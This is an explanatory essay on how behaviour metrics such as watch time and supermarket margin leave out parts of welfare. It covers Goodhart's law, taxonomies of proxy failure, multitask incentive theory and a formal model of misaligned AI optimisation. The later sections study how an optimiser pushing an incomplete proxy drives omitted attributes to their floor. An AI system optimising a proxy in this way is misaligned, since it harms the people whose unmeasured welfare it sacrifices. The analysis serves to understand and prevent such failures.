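# Optimising clicks, sales and traffic flow: how behaviour metrics leave out parts of human welfare, and whether the gap can be modelled

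## What behaviour metrics are and what Goodhart's law says about them

Many of the systems that choose what people see, what they buy or how they travel do so by maximising a number computed from behaviour, such as clicks, minutes watched, money spent or cars per hour. For example, a video service that ranks by predicted watch time estimates how many minutes each viewer would spend on each video it could show, and puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top of the screen. Estimating watch time is a research problem in its own right. *SWaT* (2024), which models watch time statistically from user behaviour, cites several earlier methods for short video alone.

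The service logs what each viewer played and for how long. It fits a model to those logs to predict how long a given viewer would watch a given video, then shows the videos with the longest predicted watch times. It logs what happens, uses the new logs to fit the next model, and repeats the process. No one asks the viewers any questions. The logs cover only the videos that the service chose to show, so earlier models affect the data used to fit later ones.

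In an invented example, viewers watch video A for 12 minutes on average, and 30% of them later call it worth their time. They watch video B for 8 minutes on average, and 80% call it worth their time. The system picks A because it compares only average watch time.

Over 1,000 showings, A produces 12,000 minutes of viewing and 300 satisfied viewers, whereas B would have produced 8,000 minutes and 800 satisfied viewers. By showing A, the service gains 4,000 minutes but loses 500 viewers who would have been glad they watched. The relative gap is wider per hour of viewing, at 1.5 satisfied viewers for A and 6 for B. This can happen without any malfunction, even when the predictions are accurate, viewers choose to press play, and neither video is dishonest.

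### The terms

Watch time is a *proxy* here, meaning a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what someone really wants. It is also a *behaviour metric*, a proxy computed from what people do. Purchases and vehicle counts are behaviour metrics too, and *engagement* covers clicks, views, likes, comments, shares and time spent. A company may want the minutes themselves, because they sell advertising. Watch time is then a proxy only from the standpoint of someone who cares how the viewers fare, but anyone who calls the choice of A a mistake is judging it from that standpoint.

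*Welfare* means how well people's lives go. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and three accounts are common. On the preference account, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the preferences the person would hold after careful thought. On the experience account, it goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. On the objective-goods account, things like knowledge, friendship and health make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The choice between these accounts hardly matters for many practical purposes. Chronic lack of sleep, for example, is bad on all three. But the accounts can give different verdicts on a harrowing documentary that a viewer did not enjoy but is glad to have seen.

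The 80% for video B is closer to a *stated preference*, what people say they want when asked, while the 12 minutes for A show a *revealed preference*, what people's choices suggest they want. The 80% is not welfare either, and survey answers have their own faults (people misremember, and some say what sounds respectable), but they contain information that the minutes lack.

An *input to welfare* is something that helps a life go well, such as sleep, quiet, company or safety. A *neglected variable* is an input to welfare that the system affects but its objective omits. Sleep is a neglected variable for the video service, because some viewers stay up late to watch. The service's objective also omits the quality of viewers' drinking water, but that isn't a neglected variable because the service doesn't affect it. For a road department that grades junctions by how little they delay drivers, traffic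 noise in nearby bedrooms is a neglected variable.

*Optimisation pressure* is how far a system searches for, or moves the world towards, higher values of its proxy. The pressure is light when a system chooses the better of two videos, and heavy when it chooses from a hundred million for every viewer, many times a day, and pays creators according to the result. A proxy can do well under light pressure and fail under heavy pressure. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the proxy still rises while welfare falls.

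### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Economists encountered a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, which they could not set directly. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen.

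Charles Goodhart, a British economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney that year that any regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

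The law still has a plausible mechanism. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician, quotes the explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. When a central bank restricts one kind of money, business can move to another kind that the bank does not count. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds the often-missed point that the law concerns genuine regularities that depended heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, so it differs from the usual warning about spurious correlation. Goodhart noticed that the authorities change their behaviour too, since whoever sets a target has a motive to show that it is being met.

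The best-known wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was tightening a line from Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her version applies to exam results and hospital waiting times as easily as to money, but it is less precise than Goodhart's. He said that a relationship between two quantities would *tend* to collapse, whereas her sentence allows no exceptions. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a target and the thing people care about can sometimes keep rising together however hard the target is pursued.

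Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, arguably made this point before either of them, as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The number stops being informative, and the activity it measures gets worse. Both happened in a school experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test. They taught the answers to specific test items, so the scores no longer measured learning and the children got worse teaching.

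The second half of Campbell's claim is the part that matters for welfare, because a ruined evening or education is the actual harm, while a ruined indicator is only a nuisance. Campbell's claim and the money-supply story both depend on people reacting to the measure, as when banks invent assets or contractors teach to the test. But the choice of A over B can happen without any such reaction, and while watch time is still being measured accurately.

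### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant set out to separate the mechanisms that all of these sayings run together. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they describe four variants. (They also warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.)

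In the *regressional* variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. In their simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so a very high score probably reflects both a high value of the goal and luck. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores ten points above average on the proxy will on average be only five points above average on the goal. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses height in basketball as its example. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, whose height it gives as 6'3".

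Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable because every inexact metric has it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it isn't Goodhart's law at all, and the objection has some merit. In the simple model, the top-scoring option is still the best bet, though it is less good than it looks. That justifies modest expectations but not dropping the proxy.

The *extremal* variant occurs when selecting for extreme values of a metric reaches a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Wind speed relates to height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned at low altitude fails higher up. On a video service, longer viewing might go with more enjoyment across ordinary sessions, but the longest sessions might come from people who fell asleep with the screen on.

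The *causal* variant arises when the optimiser's own action changes the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind. Autoplay on a video service could have a similar effect. Suppose viewers used to watch for longer when they liked a video. If the service starts playing the next video automatically, watch time will rise without viewers liking the videos any more, so it will become a less reliable sign of what they like.

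In the *adversarial* variant, other people exploit the proxy for their own goals. The traditional example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Clickbait is another example. According to *Clickbait Detection in YouTube Videos* (2021), many creators use titles and thumbnails that misrepresent the content because these bring more views and therefore more revenue. *BaitRadar* (Gamage, Labib and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that averages the outputs of six models, which analyse features such as the title, thumbnail, comments and audio transcript, and reports 98% accuracy in tests on 1,400 YouTube videos. The same problem arises wherever a score determines who gets something. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) covers algorithms that allocate resources such as consumer credit, and finds that statisticians who ignore the costs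 of manipulation tune their models in ways that leave society worse off.

### When the proxy and the neglected variable share a budget

Sleep on the video service is a different sort of case. Suppose a viewer has four hours at the end of the day to divide between videos and extra sleep. If she watches for *v* hours, she sleeps for the other 4 − *v*. Both are good for her, with diminishing returns, so let her welfare be √*v* + √(4 − *v*). Her welfare rises from 2 with no viewing to 2.73 at one hour and a peak of 2.83 at two, then falls to 2.73 at three hours and 2 at four. The proxy *v* rises throughout. Moving her from one hour to two makes her slightly better off, but a service that moves her from two to four has over-optimised.

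None of the four variants quite describes this. The service measures *v* exactly, so there is no noise, and nobody is cheating. The pattern looks extremal, because in logs from people who watch for less than two hours, more viewing would go with a better life, and the relationship reverses just beyond the data. But calling it extremal doesn't explain why the relationship reverses.

The closest case in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is a subtype they call an ignored additional cause, in which the metric relates to only some of the goal's causes. They treat the missing cause as extra noise or, if it does not behave like noise, as a flaw in the model. But with a fixed budget of time, the missing cause moves in a definite direction. Sleep falls when viewing rises because the extra minutes have to come out of something.

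*Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy article by Neth, calls this kind of proxy a *subset proxy*. A subset proxy responds to some of the features that matter and ignores the rest. Neth distinguishes it from a proxy that merely correlates with the goal and from one that counts the right features but gives them the wrong weights. His example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Research improves at first, but because time is limited, the members start to sacrifice what the count leaves out, such as significance and originality, and end up flooding journals with variations of the same paper. Neth builds on a theorem about omitted attributes that makes this pattern precise under stated conditions.

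The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A clickbait filter doesn't protect the viewer's sleep. A more accurate model of watch time would probably make her lose more sleep, because the service would get better at finding videos that keep her up. Someone has to notice that she would otherwise have spent those minutes sleeping.

Anyone who must set or judge an objective like this can start by listing the inputs to welfare that the system affects and the objective omits. They can then predict whether optimisation will damage each one, which depends a good deal on whether it draws on the same limited time, money or space as the proxy. Dropping the inputs that look safe saves effort. The next step is to test the remaining predictions, if possible with an experiment that changes how hard the system optimises for some people and leaves the others alone. Where the damage is real, they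 can find a way to measure the neglected variable, build a model that predicts it from things the system can observe, and add that model to the objective. They then need to keep checking the model against fresh measurements and be ready to stop, because it becomes a proxy itself as soon as a system optimises it, and its accuracy on old data is a statistical regularity that may break down.

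## Finding the inputs to welfare that an objective leaves out

The search for neglected variables works better if it starts with a person the system affects than with the system's logs, which contain only what someone decided to record and so miss some of these variables. The question is what she would otherwise have done with the time, money or space that the system takes up. Two more hours of video might replace sleep, a phone call or homework. Her choices also affect other people, such as a partner who wanted to talk or a child who eats what she buys. The resulting list is long, and there is usually an identifiable reason why the objective omits each item.

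### Seven conditions

An input to welfare has to meet seven conditions to enter an objective that a system computes from behaviour:

1. It leaves a trace in what people do.
2. The system logs that trace.
3. Someone can attribute it to one of the system's decisions.
4. It shows up before the measurement stops.
5. It varies in the data.
6. It falls on someone the system counts.
7. It matters to whoever sets the objective.

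The conditions form a chain, since the input drops out if any one of them fails.

Viewing records often don't reveal regret. Suppose two people watch the same video to the end and then play another. One is enjoying herself, and the other will go to bed wishing he had stopped an hour earlier. Their viewing records are identical, so no analysis of those records can tell them apart, although more detailed behavioural data sometimes allow a guess at what people feel.

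Other inputs leave a trace that the system doesn't log. A shopper who never buys vegetables at one supermarket may buy plenty at a market stall, but the supermarket's loyalty-card data will look the same as if she ate none. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a theoretical analysis of content recommendation systems, points to a similar gap online, where services collect data on engagement but rarely on how much the content benefited the user. People often build metrics from whatever data is available. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of the h-index, a citation-based score for scientists, which its inventor recommended as easy to compute from an existing database.

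A less obvious problem is attributing a loss of welfare to the choices that caused it. A ranking system learns by comparing each choice with what happened next. If it shows a one-minute video and the viewer watches 50 seconds, it credits the video with 50 seconds. But if she watches 90 of these videos and gets to bed an hour and a half late, no single video caused the lost sleep, since removing any one would have given her back a minute at most. Even with a perfect record of her sleep, the service could not work out which video to show less often. It would have to compare whole evenings, for example with and without autoplay.

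Some effects appear after measurement has stopped. A school can test in June what pupils have learned since September, but it takes decades to find out whether they became informed citizens or led satisfying lives. Manheim lists these two outcomes among the possible aims of education, and notes that grades and college completion correlate poorly with the long-term outcomes people want.

An input can also be missing because it never varies in the data. If every shop in a chain sells chocolate at the checkout, the chain's sales records cannot show how much chocolate people would buy if it didn't. In 2021 the city of Berkeley, California, created a comparison by banning sugary drinks and snacks from checkout lanes. According to HealthDay's *Banning Junk Food At Checkouts Leads To Drop In Sugar-Laden Sales* (2026), researchers studied 71 shops in Berkeley and three other Californian cities and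 found that soda sales fell substantially after the ban. Supermarkets complied most and had the largest declines, while drug stores complied least and had none. A video service that shows everyone the same popular videos has a similar problem, because it never observes who would have preferred something unusual. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* therefore proposes a policy that starts by showing a mixture of popular and niche content. In the paper's model, this policy achieves nearly the highest possible engagement and benefits users much more, but the result comes from mathematics and simulation, not a trial on a real service.

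Some objectives also leave people out. A road department that grades a junction by drivers' delay omits the pedestrian who waits two minutes to cross. Her wait is visible, brief and caused directly by the timing of the signals, so the grade omits it only because she isn't in a car.

Finally, an input can meet the other six conditions and still not matter to whoever sets the objective. A video service records exactly how much people watch at 3 a.m., but if advertisers pay the same for those minutes as for any others, the service may have no commercial reason to treat them differently.

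Knowing why a metric misses part of welfare helps in choosing a fix. A longer experiment won't detect regret that never changes behaviour, and a survey of drivers leaves out pedestrians.

### A video feed and a shop layout

The table applies the chain to a short-video feed that maximises watch time and to a supermarket layout that maximises margin, which is sales revenue minus the cost of the goods. Studies support the supermarket entries, but the feed entries are inferences from how such a service works.

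| System | Neglected variable | Trace in behaviour | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed | Sleep | Late viewing, and fewer hours when the phone lies still | The feed logs viewing but not sleep, and no one video causes a late night |
| Video feed | Regret | Often none until someone deletes the app | There is no trace to log, or it comes after the test has ended |
| Video feed | Time with friends | Fewer calls, messages and meetings | These happen in other apps or offline, and may decline too slowly for a short test |
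| Video feed | Effects on non-users | Changes in the behaviour of a partner or child | The feed counts only its own users |
| Shop layout | Diet | Purchases | The shop has no record of what people buy elsewhere or throw away, and diets can take months to change |
| Shop layout | Shopping time | The shopper's route and minutes in the shop | A till receipt records neither, and the shop may want the route to be longer |

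Layout matters to supermarkets because people buy a lot that they didn't plan to. *Modelling Customer Trajectories with Reinforcement Learning for Practical Retail Insights* (2026) reports that impulse purchases can account for 30–50% or more of supermarket sales. Shoppers will look for bread and milk wherever the shop puts them, so much of the research on layout tries to maximise "impulse profit", the profit on unplanned purchases. *Influence of Food and Beverage Companies on Retailer Marketing Strategies*, a review, cites a study of UK shops in which displays at the ends of aisles raised the volume sold by 23.2% for beer, 46.1% for spirits and 51.7% for carbonated drinks.

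The products with the highest margins tend to be bad for diets. *If government is saying the regulations are important*, a study of the officials who enforce England's rules on food placement, attributes the high margins on unhealthy food to its taste, low manufacturing costs and long shelf life. A system given only sales and margins would therefore tend to put chocolate by the checkout, even if nobody involved wanted to worsen anyone's diet.

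Vogel, Crozier and colleagues (2021), in *Altering product placement to create a healthier layout in supermarkets*, studied a change in the other direction. Three discount supermarkets in England moved fruit and vegetables to the entrance, and replaced the sweets and other unhealthy food at the checkouts and the aisle ends opposite with tissues, toothpaste and water. Three similar shops kept the old layout. After six months, each altered shop was selling about 9,820 more portions of fruit and vegetables a week than expected from its earlier trend. It was also selling about 1,575 fewer portions of confectionery, although the data are compatible with no change in confectionery sales.

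Total sales barely changed, but this doesn't show that shops can improve people's diets without losing money, because the estimate was very uncertain, the researchers couldn't choose the shops at random, and they didn't measure profit. Two other studies suggest that shops do lose some sales. In *Removing seasonal confectionery from prominent store locations and purchasing behaviour*, the value of confectionery sales fell by 3% in UK shops that moved seasonal chocolate out of prominent places, while it rose by 10% in comparable shops that didn't. *Can Healthy Checkout Counters Improve Food Purchases?* found that customers bought fewer checkout snacks when Dutch supermarkets replaced unhealthy ones with healthier ones. Unless other sales made up the difference, a system that optimises profit margin would reverse both changes.

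*Impact of supermarket fruit and vegetable placement on store sales, customer purchasing* (Vogel, Crozier and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial in 36 shops, half of which expanded their fruit and vegetable sections and moved them towards the entrance. Sales rose by about 2,525 portions per shop per week at first. By six months the estimated increase had shrunk to 1,450, and the data were again compatible with no effect.

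This trial also shows how much sales data leave out about diet. Only 31% of the women who took part bought most of their groceries from the chain, and the researchers had no records from the other supermarkets they used. At six months, women who used the altered shops reported throwing vegetables away slightly more often, so some of what people buy is not eaten. Compared with the other group, these women's diet scores had changed by −0.15 standard deviations at three months and +0.25 at six, so an evaluation that stopped at three months would have found no benefit. But the later improvement may not be real. Before the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, it was only 0.06, which could easily be chance.

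Researchers have, however, measured something close to shopping time and used the results to make it longer. In *The Effect of In-Store Travel Distance on Unplanned Spending*, Hui, Inman and colleagues (2013) tracked shoppers with radio tags and found that people who walk further make more unplanned purchases. They estimated by simulation that moving three product categories that shoppers specifically come for would raise unplanned spending by 7.2%. In a field experiment, a coupon for a product far from the shopper's planned route produced $21.29 of unplanned spending, compared with $13.83 for a product near the route.

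*Modelling Customer Trajectories with Reinforcement Learning for Practical Retail Insights* notes that long detours make shopping less convenient and can reduce overall sales, and it cites a layout model that limits how far customers walk. But if a shop sets that limit based on its own sales, the limit protects customers only from detours that would reduce those sales. For example, if a new layout added two minutes to each of 10,000 weekly trips and nobody went elsewhere as a result, customers would lose about 333 hours a week without the shop losing any sales.

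Governments have started to rule out some shop layouts. Jenneson, Pontin and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for a quasi-experimental analysis*, describe a law that since October 2022 has kept many unhealthy products away from the entrances, aisle ends and checkouts of larger shops in England. The Scottish Government's *Making healthier food choices easier* sets out similar restrictions for Scotland from October 2026. A shop can still choose the most profitable layout the law allows, without including diet in its objective, so the law's effect depends heavily on how it defines unhealthy food. *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026), a report by the Obesity Health Alliance, a campaign group, looked at 68 products of the regulated types at the aisle ends of one Tesco superstore. It estimated that 45 of them pass the nutritional test now in force, which dates from 2004/05, but would fail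 the updated one. This is only one shop, but it suggests that many of the products the law was meant to move can stay where they are.

### A loss that appears after the test

The length of a test can decide whether a change looks good or bad. Suppose a video service has a million users who each watch for 60 minutes a day, or 60 million minutes in total. A change to the feed lifts watch time per user by 2% at once, but it also irritates people, and an extra 0.1% of the remaining users leave each week. After *n* weeks, total watch time relative to its starting level is

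1.02 × 0.999ⁿ

After one week this comes to 1.019, so a one-week test shows a gain of 1.9% and the service adopts the change. After 20 weeks, about 980,200 users are watching 61.2 minutes each, and the total is just below 60 million minutes. After a year it is 3.2% below that level. Cumulative viewing takes longer to fall behind, but by week 39 it is also lower than it would have been without the change.

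The departures begin in the first week, but they are hard to detect. Suppose the test compares two groups of 100,000 users, and 2% of users leave in an ordinary week. The change then causes about 100 extra departures on top of 2,000, but chance alone would often produce a difference of 60 or more between the groups. A larger or longer test would show whether the change caused the extra departures. The metric can also hide them if the service tracks minutes per *active* user, because people who leave drop out of the calculation. The average can then stay 2% up as long as any users remain.

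In this example the service eventually loses what it was trying to gain, so it has a reason of its own to run longer tests. That reason disappears if the harm never reduces use. Suppose the change instead moves some viewing from the early evening to after midnight. People sleep less, but nobody leaves the service. Watch time is 2% higher after one week, 20 weeks and ten years, so no test of watch time, however long, will show a problem. If tired people also find it harder to stop watching, the harm will raise watch time further.

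### Why rewarding one task draws effort from another

A stronger reward can make things worse when an omitted input competes with the one that the objective rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked this out for employment contracts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. The worker divides her effort between several tasks in the way that is best for her, given how tiring the work is.

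One of their examples is a teacher who can teach basic skills, which a test measures, or higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. To add some numbers, suppose she is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The head teacher asks for 20 hours on each, and she agrees. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. An hour on basic skills is as tiring as an hour on thinking, but only the first earns her anything extra, so she moves all her time to basic skills. She may even work 45 hours instead of 40. If the benefit to pupils is the square root of the hours on basic skills multiplied by the hours on thinking, it has fallen from 20 to 0.

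This happens even though the teacher, unlike the contractors in Texarkana, really does teach basic skills and the test measures them perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of the result for a customer who can measure how punctual a building contractor is but not how careful or helpful. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind taking risks.

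Real teachers wouldn't drop everything that earns no bonus, and in a milder version of the model the tasks compete only in part. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus rate is

*b* = *V*₁ − *s* × *V*₂

Here *V*₁ is the value to the school of another hour on the measured task, *V*₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and *s* is how many hours the teacher takes away from the unmeasured task for each hour she adds to the measured one. If both values are 1 and *s* is a half, the best bonus is half of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If *V*₂ is 2 instead, the best bonus is zero. If the tasks help each other, *s* is negative and the bonus should be higher than if they had no effect on each other. If the teacher dislikes risk, noise in the test also lowers the best bonus.

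The school cannot reward the unmeasured task directly, so the only financial way to get more effort into it is to pay less for the measured one. Weak incentives on both tasks can therefore be best. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. This fits the model, although firms might do it for other reasons.

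The model assumes that people do some useful work without a bonus, so it applies fairly directly to engineers whose bonuses depend on watch time, or to creators who earn money per view. It applies less well to a ranking algorithm, which would order videos arbitrarily if it had no reward for watch time, and would do nothing to protect viewers' sleep. For an algorithm, the nearest equivalent of a weak bonus is to stop optimising well short of the maximum.

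Another remedy in the paper is to split up the work, so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. This helps when the scarce resource is an employee's effort, but not when a viewer's watching and sleep take time from the same evening.

### Unmeasured, unused and unmeasurable

An input may be missing because nobody has measured it, because someone has measured it but the objective doesn't use it, or because nobody knows how to measure it. The objective looks the same in all three cases, but they need very different remedies.

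Nobody measured customers' time in the first supermarket trial, and Vogel and colleagues list it among the costs that their economic analysis left out. The researchers could have timed customers with a stopwatch or used radio tags like those of Hui and colleagues, so the obstacle is money and effort.

The healthiness of what a supermarket sells is closer to an input that is measured but not used. The shop records every item it sells, and nutritional information is available for most packaged food, so working out what share of sales is unhealthy is mostly arithmetic. In October 2026 the Obesity Health Alliance was still asking the UK government to publish its consultation on making businesses report this kind of figure. More research would add little here, because someone has to decide to use the number, and an owner who knows of a harm may have reasons to leave it out of the objective.

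The hardest case is an input that nobody knows how to measure. For example, years of recommendations might change what a person wants out of life. To measure that change as a gain or a loss, someone would have to know what she would have wanted otherwise and judge which set of wants was better for her. Manheim warns that goals are sometimes unclear, or conflict because the people choosing the metric disagree, and that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than none. When an input can't be measured, there is a good argument for optimising the measurable part less strongly, as in the teacher's contract, instead of adding the closest available proxy.

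People can be too quick to class an input as unmeasurable. Regret about an evening of videos may be impossible to read from clicks, but the service can measure it by asking a sample of viewers the next morning whether they are glad they watched.

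## Predicting whether optimisation will damage what is left out

A search like this can turn up dozens of neglected variables, and few organisations can afford to run an experiment on each one. Optimisation puts some variables at far greater risk than others, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a small mathematical model that helps identify them. The paper is about AI systems, but its model applies to any process that pushes up a number.

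The model describes the state of the world as a list of *attributes*, numbers that each give the level of something people care about. The total value of a state rises with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses more resources, and the total used must stay within a fixed limit, so some combinations of attributes are impossible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. An optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows. It can take any route to that point.

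The viewer who divides four hours between videos and extra sleep is a case with two attributes, viewing and sleep. Her budget is the four hours, each attribute has a floor of zero, and the proxy counts only viewing.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 shows that if the process settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly, which would free some of the budget without changing the proxy. It could then use that budget to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, which would increase the proxy. So the process would not yet have settled.

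This works only if reducing the omitted attribute can raise the proxy, so the same proxy can be safe for one decision and harmful for another. *Constructing Goodhart*, a blog post, illustrates this with the old story of Soviet factories that had to produce as many nails as possible and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In the post's simplified factory, the number of nails is a good basis for deciding how many machines to use, because the machines affect nothing else. It is a bad basis for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails by making each one smaller.

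Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off. An attribute falling to its floor is a loss, but the attributes in the proxy have improved, and that gain could be larger than the loss.

### A content feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Total value is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designer uses A + B as the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

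The paper shows the outcome in a graph. The sums in the table are a worked illustration that does not come from the paper. It adds a minimum of zero for each attribute and compares two starting points. A and B rise together in both runs.

| Run | State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget already used up | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
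| | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Budget to spare | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6 | 12 |
| | (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3) | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the first run, value rises from 16 to 20, then falls to 14.1, so people end up worse off than they began. Value is back at 16 when the proxy reaches 99% of its maximum, so the entire net loss of 1.9 points occurs as the proxy gains its last 1%.

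The second run ends in the same state as the first, but value rises from 12 to 14.1, so people end up better off. The system had spare budget at first, so it could raise revenue and quality without reducing diversity or well-being. It still over-optimised, because value would have been 18.8 if it had stopped when the spare budget ran out.

Total value rises and then falls because the exchange rate between attributes changes. At the start of the first run, lowering C from 7 to 6.9 frees enough budget to raise A from 1 to about 1.55. Near the end, lowering C from 1 to 0.9 raises A only from 7 to about 7.01. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value gained per unit of budget an attribute's *sensitivity*. They prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small increases in it raise total value, provided the optimiser lowers an omitted attribute only to free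 budget for one in the proxy.

The model therefore predicts an early improvement even for a system that will later do harm. If welfare rises in a pilot, that is good evidence about the effect of slightly more optimisation but weak evidence about the eventual outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern using a different model. When a proxy carries limited information about the true goal, a sufficiently capable optimiser does worse than the status quo, but with some proxies a sufficiently limited optimiser does better.

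The outcome also depends on how many attributes the proxy covers. If the proxy is the sum of *J* of the four attributes, the optimiser divides the whole budget equally among those *J*, and the final value is 10 × √*J*, or 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. If the starting value is 16, optimising a proxy with one or two attributes eventually leaves the value below where it started. A proxy with three attributes still raises the value overall, although the fourth attribute falls to zero.

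### How far value can fall

Theorem 2 concerns how bad the final state can be. It considers all the states that the budget allows, ignoring the floors, whose value is at least some level *u*. The theorem requires this set to be *compact* for every *u*, which here means that it includes its edges and is bounded. Pushing the world too far in any direction therefore makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs both tend to produce this, because each further gain in one attribute requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere.

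If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually takes value below any given level *u*. The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can still lower the omitted attribute slightly to raise the proxy score. The resulting state must be worth less than *u*, because it scores higher than every state worth *u* or more. An optimiser that gets close enough to the maximum proxy score therefore ends up below *u*. The theorem also includes the converse. If compactness fails, an optimiser can push at least one proxy to its limit without value having to stay below some chosen level.

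The four-attribute feed doesn't really illustrate this, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case that meets the theorem's conditions. −3 and 3 have the same square, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. Even with no floors, value would stop falling at 14.1.

### Better conditions for predicting harm

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

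He illustrates the weakness with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Value is *x* + *y*, neither can go below zero, and the budget limits 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, the optimiser ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Someone who starts with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, but someone who starts with 2 of each rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which person ends up worse off. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and here beauty reaches zero before the second person has lost enough of it to be worse off overall.

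Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any measure of value that has a lower limit. Suppose someone scores every state from 0 to 1 instead of on an unlimited scale, but keeps the states in the same order. The optimiser still ends in the same place, and the first person is still worse off there. But every state is now worth at least 0, so the set of states worth at least 0 is everything the budget allows. That set is unbounded once the floors are ignored, so compactness fails. This objection matters in practice because a welfare survey with answers from 0 to 10 also has a lower limit.

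Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, the optimiser ends with every omitted attribute at its floor, so it does not reach a best state. The assumption is modest because it doesn't require anyone to put numbers on value or even to rank most states, as long as some state is best.

*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition depends only on how states are ranked, so rescaling their scores in any way that keeps the order makes no difference.

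As Neth words it, though, Actual Balance misses some cases of harm. The feed that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) is worth 16 and fails the condition, because a state with no community well-being can still be worth 17.3 (with the other three attributes at 5.77 each), and the same is true of diversity. Yet the optimiser reduces this feed's value to 14.1, because it lowers both omitted attributes to zero and the best state with both at zero is worth only that much. So Actual Balance is enough to predict harm but isn't necessary for it. It is more useful to compare the current state with the best state in which *all* the omitted attributes are at their floors. If the current state is better, the optimiser will eventually do harm, since it has to finish in one of those states.

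Neth also measures the damage in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the difference in true value between the best possible state and the one the optimiser reaches, and the *actual proxy loss* is the difference between today's state and the one it reaches. For the feed, the ideal loss is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 from either starting point. The actual loss is 1.9 from (1, 1, 7, 7) and −2.1, a gain, from (3, 3, 3, 3). Someone deciding whether to measure the omitted attributes needs the ideal loss. If the measurements would let them maximise true value, they would be worth up to 5.9, even where the proxy alone would have improved on today.

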